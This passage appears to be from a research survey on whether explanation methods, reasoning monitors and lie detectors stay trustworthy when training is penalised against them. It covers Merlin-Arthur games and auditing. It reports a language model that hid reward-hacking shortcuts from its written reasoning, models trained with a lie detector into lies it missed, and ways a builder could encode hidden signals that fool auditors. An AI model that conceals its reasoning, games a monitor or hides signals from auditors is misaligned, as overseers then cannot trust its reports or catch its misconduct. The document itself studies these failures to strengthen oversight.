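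For pneumonia, GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49. The network therefore relied less on the direction of the X-ray, but it was still no better than chance. ActDiff did best on this task, but its saliency maps overlapped the correct region less than the ordinary network's did, so a developer who selected models by their maps would have rejected it.

These results show that, on realistic images, a better saliency map is poor evidence that a network relies less on the penalized features. They don't show that saliency penalties generally teach networks to hide what they use. Viviano and colleagues used small samples and extreme shifts between training and test data, and they caution against drawing firm conclusions about other settings.

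### Features that return in another form

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) provides a more encouraging result. In a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, and an ordinary network trained to recognise hair colour failed on blond men. The paper penalised features with inconsistent attributions and reports better performance on the worst-case images. This better performance is stronger evidence of reduced reliance on gender than the paper's improved saliency maps, because the penalty acted directly on attributions.

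A penalty on a network's internal activations may fail to remove the feature it targets. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background habitat helps predict the type of bird. Researchers can find a direction that represents habitat by averaging a network's activations for each habitat and taking the difference, then penalise the network for relying on that direction. The paper's mathematical model predicts that the network will rebuild the habitat feature in a direction at right angles to the original, and the paper reports that many of its practical predictions hold.

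Nobody in that experiment wanted to hide the habitat, but using it still improved the network's accuracy, and the penalty covered only one way of representing it. An overseer who kept checking the original direction could miss the rebuilt part. Recomputing the direction during training makes the rebuilt part harder to miss. In one version, the researchers recomputed the direction at every step and removed the habitat information along it before the network made its prediction. Probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, could still identify the habitat from the activations before removal, with an AUC above 0.96, but the habitat feature had become entangled with the bird. The probe results show that the information was present but don't establish that the network used it.

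### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has reported a clearer case of unintended evasion, in a language model. Such models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, also called reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

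According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model discussed shortcuts less openly during training but did not take fewer of them. The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while solution characteristics associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure could exaggerate how much the model concealed. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer such words when it did mention a shortcut. Even so, an overseer who relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many shortcuts as before.

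In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But both were single runs, and the one with the penalty was small and not part of any production model. Other models might respond differently. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, which could make this kind of evasion easier for them.

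Written reasoning is easier to separate from behaviour than a verified explanation is. The model produces its reasoning as text, just as it produces its answer, and nothing requires the two to agree. Training can therefore lower the penalty by changing the model's wording without affecting the shortcut. A solver, by contrast, calculates an abductive explanation from the function that makes the decisions, so training can change the explanation only by changing that function somewhere in the stated domain. Saliency maps lie between these two cases. Software calculates them from the model, but training can flatten a gradient without removing the feature's influence.

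The Google result supports the general argument, because training produced evasion that nobody wanted. But it is weak evidence about how often training would teach models to evade formal explanations.

### When training with a lie detector produces honesty

The experiments so far vary the penalty but not the quality of the test. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied both the test and the training method, so their study is useful here even though a lie detector doesn't explain decisions.

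They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive reply denies it. Their detector was a simple classifier that used the activations of an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The labels gave an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The detector influenced the model's training only through these labels.

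If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

An honest model earns 1, so indiscriminate lying pays only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. A model that learns which lies escape detection can earn up to 2, whatever the value of $t$. Evasion was therefore always the most profitable strategy, but the models did not always learn it:

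- Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several replies to each question and learns from their rewards. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained model lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8% of cases.
- They also used DPO, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of replies and doesn't try out its own. At realistic detection rates, it lied less than 25% of the time.
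- A stronger penalty for departing from an initial reference model reduced lying. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate close to zero under GRPO, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies.

The threshold of 70% to 75% is far above one third, which suggests that training with GRPO had led the models to lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the deceptive models nearly always evaded the detector used in training.

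These results undermine the claim that training always finds evasive models more easily than honest ones. Which kind it finds more easily depends on how often the test fails, how freely the model can try alternatives, and how close training keeps it to an honest starting point. A low failure rate may not keep models honest if training improves. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the models seem to have stayed honest because the reward model, a second network that learned to predict the labels, had too few examples of undetected lies to learn from. A more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate.

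The study used one dataset and simulated labellers, and its language models had already been trained to be honest, so the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other tasks. For explanations, the closest equivalent of the detection rate is the proportion of models still using gender that the overseer's test would catch. That proportion may be low if the test looks for only one direction or one pattern of gradients.

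### Whether the overseer would notice

An overseer who relies on the same explanations that influenced training is unlikely to notice evasion. Even when explanations haven't influenced training, people can miss a forbidden feature they don't already suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models on bone-age X-rays in which a tag on the image coincided with one class. It compared four feature attribution methods on these and other models, and concluded that such explanations may be ineffective when the user doesn't know which false clue to look for.

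But an overseer may have other evidence. Ross et al. and Viviano et al. could measure how much their models relied on a false clue because they had test images in which the clue no longer worked. Google analysed the model's solutions separately from its reasoning. An auditor can test for reliance on a named feature, such as gender, by resubmitting an application with that entry changed. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a second monitor, which has no influence on training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

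These examples may make evasion look easier to detect than it is, because researchers who failed to notice it would not have published it. Checking is also harder when the forbidden information reaches the model through a proxy that nobody has identified. In the X-ray experiments, the researchers knew which hospital had supplied each image and could reverse the correlation. For example, a lender would have to suspect that part-time work was a proxy before it could run the equivalent test.

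### Training towards a proved property

Suppose the lender instead penalises a model whenever every abductive explanation for refusing an applicant includes gender. By the lemma on necessary features, if the domain includes a man who is otherwise identical to a refused woman, the model can avoid the penalty only by giving both the same decision.

Satisfying the proved property therefore changes the model's decision function. Flattening the gradient is no longer enough, at least for the applicants the lender has checked. Each new applicant needs a new proof unless the solver has proved the property for every input in the domain.

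Training for accuracy still rewards a model for using any forbidden information that the property allows. The model that uses part-time work as a proxy satisfies the property as well as the honest model does, so training will favour the proxy. Training could also make several features interchangeable, as in the majority vote between race and two proxies, so that no single one is necessary. Penalising the protected feature whenever it appears in *any* explanation would prevent that arrangement, but not the use of proxies alone. A developer might also try several domains or sets of constraints and keep the one that gives the cleanest explanations. This would also select for clean explanations, although not by gradient descent, and the developer might regard it as routine tuning.

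What training rewards also depends on the type of verifier. Training against a sound verifier rewards models that are easy to verify, as when Wicker and colleagues trained networks to behave more linearly near each input. Such training can't reward a model for exploiting a false proof, as long as the verifier models the deployed arithmetic correctly. A test that searches for counterexamples but can't rule them out passes a model whenever the search fails, so training against it may favour models on which the search works badly.

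### Networks trained to give sufficient reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, trained networks to produce a sufficient reason along with each prediction. The network has two outputs, a class and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation $S$. During training, the network then receives a second version of the input, in which the features in $S$ keep their values and the others change. The loss is

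$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{faith}}+\xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a different prediction on the altered input, and the third penalises long explanations. A network can reduce the second term by including more features in its explanation or by becoming less sensitive to the features it leaves out, so training changes the explanation and the function together.

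In the version closest to an abductive explanation, an attack searches for the most damaging change to the pixels the explanation doesn't name, changing each by at most 0.12. The table shows the results.

| Images | Pixels in the explanation | Explanations that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
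| ImageNet photographs | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

The attack follows gradients towards a counterexample and can miss one, so even the explanations counted in the 99.28% figure are not proved. The attack showed that the explanation was false for nearly one in five ImageNet photographs. The advantage is that the network needs only a fraction of a millisecond per explanation, although training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

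The short explanations for digits are also less impressive than they seem. When Bassan and colleagues ran SIS, an existing explanation method, on an ordinary network, its explanations contained 2.35% of the pixels, and 98.08% of the explanations withstood the same kind of attack. At this distance limit, the prediction rarely changed, no matter which pixels were held fixed. A short explanation may show that the network resists small changes without revealing much about what it uses, as with the empty explanation that VeriX found for a handwritten zero.

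Another version replaced the unnamed pixels with random values. Explanations then contained only 0.65% of the pixels, about five per digit, and the prediction stayed the same for 99.11% of images. A person could not recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by noise. The network may have learned to treat particular pixels as codes for particular digits whenever the rest of the image is noise. It could then classify real images in some other way. The result would resemble a scaffolded classifier, though nobody would have intended it. Bassan and colleagues did not investigate this hypothesis. Merlin-Arthur training, which adds an explainer that tries to mislead the classifier, addresses a similar danger.

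A proof over the whole domain would rule out this convention, because it would cover images that differ only slightly from the real one as well as the noisy images that random sampling nearly always produces. If the five pixels did not determine the network's answer on near-copies of the real image, the solver would find a counterexample.

Bassan and colleagues measured the size of the explanations, the time needed to produce them and whether they were sufficient. They did not include a forbidden feature or test whether a network would keep using one after it disappeared from the explanations. It is uncertain whether anyone has tested this for networks trained on sufficient reasons. A direct test would train such networks on decisions known to discriminate by gender, with a penalty whenever gender appears in an explanation. The researchers would then check whether changing only the gender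 entry affects decisions, and whether approval rates differ between men and women with similar finances. If changing the entry had no effect but approval rates still differed in a way that an unpenalised proxy for gender could explain, training would have moved the discrimination outside what the explanations cover.

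## Explanations that must withstand an adversary

Bassan and colleagues trained networks to explain themselves, but the networks may have learned to use a few pixels as a code for the answer. This can happen whenever one program chooses an explanation and another bases a decision on it, because training rewards the two programs for agreeing on any signal that works. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adds a third program that tries to exploit such signals.

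### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Merlin and Arthur take their names from a two-party protocol in complexity theory, and Morgana is the added adversary. Arthur is a classifier that never receives a whole input. Merlin receives the whole input and selects a few features to show Arthur so that Arthur will choose the right class. Morgana selects features from the same input to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of the two made the selection, and may answer "don't know". After training, Merlin and Arthur make the decisions together, and Merlin's selection is the explanation.

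An explanation of this kind can't leave out a feature that Arthur used, because Arthur received nothing else. But Merlin's choice of features can carry information. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea whenever the picture contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would soon classify every picture correctly, although neither patch shows a boat or an island.

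Morgana can exploit this code. Given a picture of a boat, she shows Arthur the sky, and he answers "island". Arthur can avoid such mistakes only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. The code then no longer works, so Merlin has to show something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as a sail.

Wäldchen and colleagues observed such codes in an experiment with handwritten digits from 1 to 5. Without Morgana, Arthur still made few errors even when Merlin's selections were too small to identify the digit. With Morgana, the researchers' measure of hidden communication fell to zero, and Arthur made more errors on the smallest selections.

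Codes can also arise in text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of networks in which one selects part of a review and the other classifies the review from that part. In an example the paper describes as cherry-picked, the first network selected a single full stop from a beer review, and the second correctly classified the review as positive about the beer's appearance.

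They then trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, regardless of how useful that text was. A classifier trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on whole reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. However, the first classifier did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the fragments.

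Stronger evidence came from an attacker that selected text to produce the opposite answer. It succeeded very often against ordinary pairs of networks, and about half the time against pairs trained to resist it. This training also brought the words the pairs selected closer to those people had marked as relevant. The F1 score for this overlap rose in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9 points out of 100. None of these experiments was intended to make the networks develop a code.

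### What the error rates guarantee

The Merlin-Arthur paper derives a guarantee from two error rates that an auditor can measure on test data. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the share of inputs for which Arthur does not choose the right class when given Merlin's features. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the share for which Arthur chooses the wrong class when given Morgana's features, where "don't know" does not count as wrong. The auditor calculates each rate separately for the two classes and uses the higher value.

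The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features. Take a random input $y$, let Merlin select features $M(y)$ from it, and then take a random input $x$ that has the same features. Precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class $c$:

$$\Pr(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\mathbb{P}_{x}\bigl[c(x)=c(y)\mid M(y)\subseteq x\bigr]\Bigr]$$

If the classes are equally common, uninformative features have a precision of 0.5, and features that determine the class have a precision of 1. Anchors uses a similar measure but calculates it on altered copies of an input. Here both inputs come from the real data, so a scaffolding attack gains nothing by changing the model's behaviour on artificial inputs.

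The theorem states that

$$\Pr(M)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r}{1-\epsilon_c+r/B}\qquad\text{with}\qquad r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

The quantity $r$ is the soundness error adjusted by two constants, $\kappa$ and $\alpha$. $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses to convince Arthur, and equals 1 if they succeed equally often. The asymmetric feature correlation $\kappa$ describes whether features are spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other.

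The table gives the guaranteed precision when both error rates are 0.05 and the classes are equally common. The last column converts that precision into bits of information about the class, where 1 bit would identify the class with certainty.

| $\kappa$ | $\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 bits |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.18 bits |
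| 5 | 0.2 | 0.38 | none |

A dataset of 14 pictures shows why $\kappa$ matters. The first class has six pictures of one fish each and a seventh with six fruits. The second has six pictures of one fruit each and a seventh with six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is informative. Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, and Morgana can exploit it only on those two. Both error rates are therefore only 1/7, although the true precision is 0.5. In this dataset $\kappa$ is 6, and the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is consistent with the true value.

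Being able to answer "don't know" also matters. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained to resist attack had to choose a class, so an attack success rate of 50% is a soundness error of about 0.5. At their accuracy of roughly 86%, the theorem would guarantee a precision of only 0.49, even if the other constants were 1. The guarantee might be much stronger if nearly even predictions counted as "don't know".

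Precision is also an average, so a guarantee of 0.90 can hold when explanations are fully informative for 80% of applicants and worthless for the other 20%. The theorem requires checking error rates separately for approved and refused applicants, but not for men and women, so all the worthless explanations could go to women.

### An attempt to hide sex

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a builder could use Merlin to conceal discrimination. They first removed marital status and relationship, which strongly indicate sex, from the Adult data. They then trained Arthur to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show Arthur one feature per person, and searched for the one most likely to get the intended answer.

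To imitate a dishonest builder, they added a penalty $\beta$ to Merlin's training loss whenever Merlin showed the sex feature. Arthur's loss was $(1-\gamma)L_M+\gamma L_{\widehat M}$, where $L_M$ penalises wrong answers to Merlin and $L_{\widehat M}$ penalises being misled by Morgana. With $\gamma=0$, Arthur isn't trained for soundness. With $\gamma=0.67$, they selected models that withstood Morgana at least 90% of the time.

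| Soundness required | Penalty for showing sex | What Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Sex | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur still discriminated, but Morgana could mislead Arthur |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminated successfully |
| Yes | 10 | Other features | Accuracy fell to 45% |
| Yes, with marital status and relationship restored | 10 | Mostly relationship | Accuracy was 71% |

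The second row is the boat-and-island code again. An auditor who read the explanations would find that the company had accepted people for their education and rejected others for their working hours. To expose the code, the auditor could show Arthur a rejected woman's education instead of her working hours, and Arthur would accept her.

When the builder had to maintain soundness, the lighter penalty did not keep sex out of the explanation. The heavier penalty did, but accuracy dropped to 45%, which Wäldchen and colleagues describe as close to chance and as the end of the discrimination. That conclusion may not hold, because Arthur could also answer "don't know". If most of the other 55% of answers were "don't know" rather than mistakes, Arthur would still have been sorting many people by sex. The outcome for applicants would then depend on what the company did with the undecided cases.

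In the last row, the explanation was informative but did not mention sex. The theorem permits this because a person's relationship to the rest of the household, such as "husband", indicates sex. An auditor who looked only for the word "sex" would miss this proxy and pass the model, though reading the explanations would reveal it.

For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with Arthur's architecture on the same task. They trained a separate network for each of six gradient-based attribution methods, penalising the importance that the method assigned to sex. All the networks predicted sex with about 98% accuracy, yet none of the attributions highlighted it strongly. A network without access to sex reached at most 75%, so the manipulated networks must still have been using it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ordinary networks received every feature and Arthur received only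 one.

### Whether the auditor's Morgana is strong enough

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use such classifiers for decisions such as hiring. The auditor would treat the company's past decisions as the correct classes and use a separate Morgana to measure soundness. The auditor would need access to show Arthur any selection of features, and would need to know that the company uses the same Arthur for its real decisions.

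The theorem then depends on the auditor's Morgana being about as capable as the company's Merlin. If Morgana succeeds only a fifth as often as Merlin, a measured soundness error of 0.05 is no better than an error of 0.25 against an equally capable Morgana.

The Merlin-Arthur paper constructs a case in which Morgana fails almost completely. In one class, every picture has $k$ bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed number $s$. Each of these pictures has a partner in the other class that contains the same $k$ pixels and many others. Merlin shows the $k$ pixels for the first class and any $k+1$ bright pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or counts the pixels, and is always right. The $k$ pixels are uninformative because they appear equally often in both classes. But to exploit this, Morgana would have to find $k$ pixels that add up to $s$ in a picture from the second class. This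 is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so the auditor would measure almost perfect soundness for an uninformative explanation.

A company would have to design such a code deliberately, like a cryptographic backdoor. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training would rarely find one, because Merlin and Arthur must learn the code from examples and it must also work on new data. They also have no way to confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a given dataset.

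For short explanations of tabular data, the auditor can avoid both assumptions. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of the Adult data's 14 features, so a program can try them all. An exhaustive search can't miss a feature that would mislead Arthur, so $\alpha$ is at least 1. Wäldchen and colleagues also prove that $\kappa$ is never larger than the number of possible explanations for one input. If a lender's explanations name a single feature out of twelve, $\kappa$ is at most 12. With equally common classes and both error rates at 0.05, the guaranteed precision is 0.56, which is barely useful. If the lender reduces the soundness error to 0.01, the guaranteed precision rises to 0.84, which an auditor could reasonably demand from a small loan model.

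The auditor also needs enough test cases. With 1,000 cases in each class, the paper's formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 0.047 on each error rate at 95% confidence. If both measured rates are 0.05 and the other constants are 1, this margin lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to about 0.81.

On pairs of handwritten digits, the researchers could estimate precision directly because several pictures often shared the same selected pixels. The estimate was always above the theoretical lower limit calculated with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ at about 1, and was close to it when more pixels were selected. This supports their assumptions for one very simple dataset, and they call for more extensive tests.

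### From pixels to concepts

The original game works poorly on realistic photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version in which Merlin selects pixels classified only 35% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The paper's own version first uses the vision-language model CLIP to score each photograph on thousands of verbal concepts. Merlin then shows Arthur 32 of these scores. The table gives accuracy (completeness) and, in brackets, the share of cases in which Morgana did not get a wrong answer from Arthur.

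| Dataset | Ordinary network | Game with pixels | Game with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 81% | 15% (96%) | 83% (99.99%) |
| ImageNet | 76% | 35% (99.7%) | 67% (99.9%) |
| COCOLogic (photographs sorted by logical rules) | 66% | 43% (98%) | 75% (98%) |

The results for pixels show that high soundness is not enough by itself, since an Arthur that always answers "don't know" can't be misled. Using concepts instead of pixels, Arthur is both accurate and hard to mislead, so the game scales to large collections of photographs.

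The precision guarantee does not scale with it. Turan and colleagues state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ generally cannot be estimated from data, and that their soundness figures apply only to the Morgana they trained. Precision can't be measured either, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same scores for the same 32 concepts. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as motivation for the design, not as a certificate.

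The concepts also give a dishonest builder a new way to deceive an auditor. Morgana attacks the selection of concepts, but the game doesn't test whether a concept's score means what its name suggests. Arthur receives the scores as numbers, so a builder who controlled the concept extractor could hide a person's sex in the decimal places of the score for "office". The builder would have to make the hidden signal hard for Morgana to exploit, or let it appear consistently enough to be informative. In the second case the game would work as intended, but the auditor would still see only the word "office".

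The game also can't remove a false clue that is reliable throughout the training data. Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of simple objects, in which an irrelevant property such as a cube's grey colour indicated the class during training but not in the test. On the version with three classes, their classifier's accuracy dropped by 5.2 percentage points when the clue disappeared, compared with 3.7 for a similar classifier trained without the game. When 1% of the training pictures lacked the clue, their classifier's accuracy dropped by 2.3 points and the other's by 4.3. Morgana needs some examples in which the clue is misleading, and a lender whose past decisions all follow the same prejudice might have none.

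### Games between language models

Researchers have also applied prover-verifier games, the wider family that includes Merlin-Arthur classifiers, to language models. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses existing models without further training and claims no formal soundness. The verifier separated right answers from wrong ones well on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the answers it accepted were hardly more likely to be right than those it rejected. The paper attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. An auditor's model would have the same problem if it had less knowledge of lending than the lender's model.

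*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the model that solves a problem from a translator that rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check. A second, "sneaky" translator tries to get wrong solutions accepted. The paper proves that if the verifier commits to its strategy first and all players then respond optimally, the result is complete, sound and faithful to the original solution. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier exists. Wäldchen and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for a similar assumption, because in many classification problems no strategy is perfect when explanations must be short.

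The rules of the game matter as much as the players' abilities. In debate, a related proposal, the judge considers both sides' evidence together. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which this lets an uninformative code succeed. Each input is a pair of numbers, and every number appears in one pair of each class. For instance, (3, 4) belongs to the first class, while (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to the second. Merlin always shows the smaller number. Of the pairs that fit everything shown, Arthur chooses the one with the largest total. If the input is (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3. If Morgana shows the 4, only (3, 4) fits. If she shows the 3 instead, both (3, 4) and (3, 2) fit, and Arthur chooses (3, 4) because its total is larger. Arthur is right either way, although neither number indicates the class by itself. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur has to judge Morgana's evidence on its own,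 so this code would fail on some inputs.

### Attacking the parts that an explanation leaves out

An adversary can also test explanations of a model's internal workings. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple components that add up to the original weights. For any given text, they look for a small set of components $S$ that accounts for the model's output. The other components should then be irrelevant, so that one could weaken or remove them in any combination without changing the output much:

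$$f\Bigl(x;\ \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i+\sum_{i\notin S}m_i\theta_i\Bigr)\approx f(x;\theta)\qquad\text{for all } m_i\in[0,1]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a component, $\theta$ is the sum of all components, and $m_i$ is the fraction of an unlisted component that remains. An abductive explanation has the same structure, with input features in place of components.

Nobody can try every combination of fractions. An earlier method chose them at random, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues train against fractions that an adversary chooses to damage the output. Suppose the unlisted components include 100 pairs in which one component adds 1 to the output and the other subtracts 1. Removing all 200 components changes nothing. Removing a random fraction of each typically shifts the output by about 4, because most of the changes offset one another. An adversary who removes only the negative member of each pair shifts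 it by 100. An explanation that omits all 200 components would pass the full-removal test and might pass the random test, but it would fail the adversarial test.

How much of this robustness an explanation needs depends on its use. To explain one output, it may be enough that the listed components reproduce it when all the others are removed. Combining explanations requires more. If one set of components explains the decision on one applicant and a second set explains the decision on another, the two sets together should explain both decisions. They will if each explanation holds under every combination of the unlisted components, but they may not if researchers tested each explanation only with all the unlisted components removed. An overseer would need the stronger property to conclude that a component plays no part in any lending decision.

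Under the strictest test, an explanation may also need to list components that make no difference in practice, because it must hold for every combination. Some combinations produce networks that nobody would ever run, just as a domain with every combination of values includes applicants who could not exist.

The adversary in this method is a search procedure that can miss damaging combinations, so passing the test does not prove that none exist. The language model was also an ordinary one trained on a public text dataset. A builder who expected the test might train a network whose damaging combinations are hard to find, and the overseer would then have the same problem as an auditor whose Morgana is too weak.
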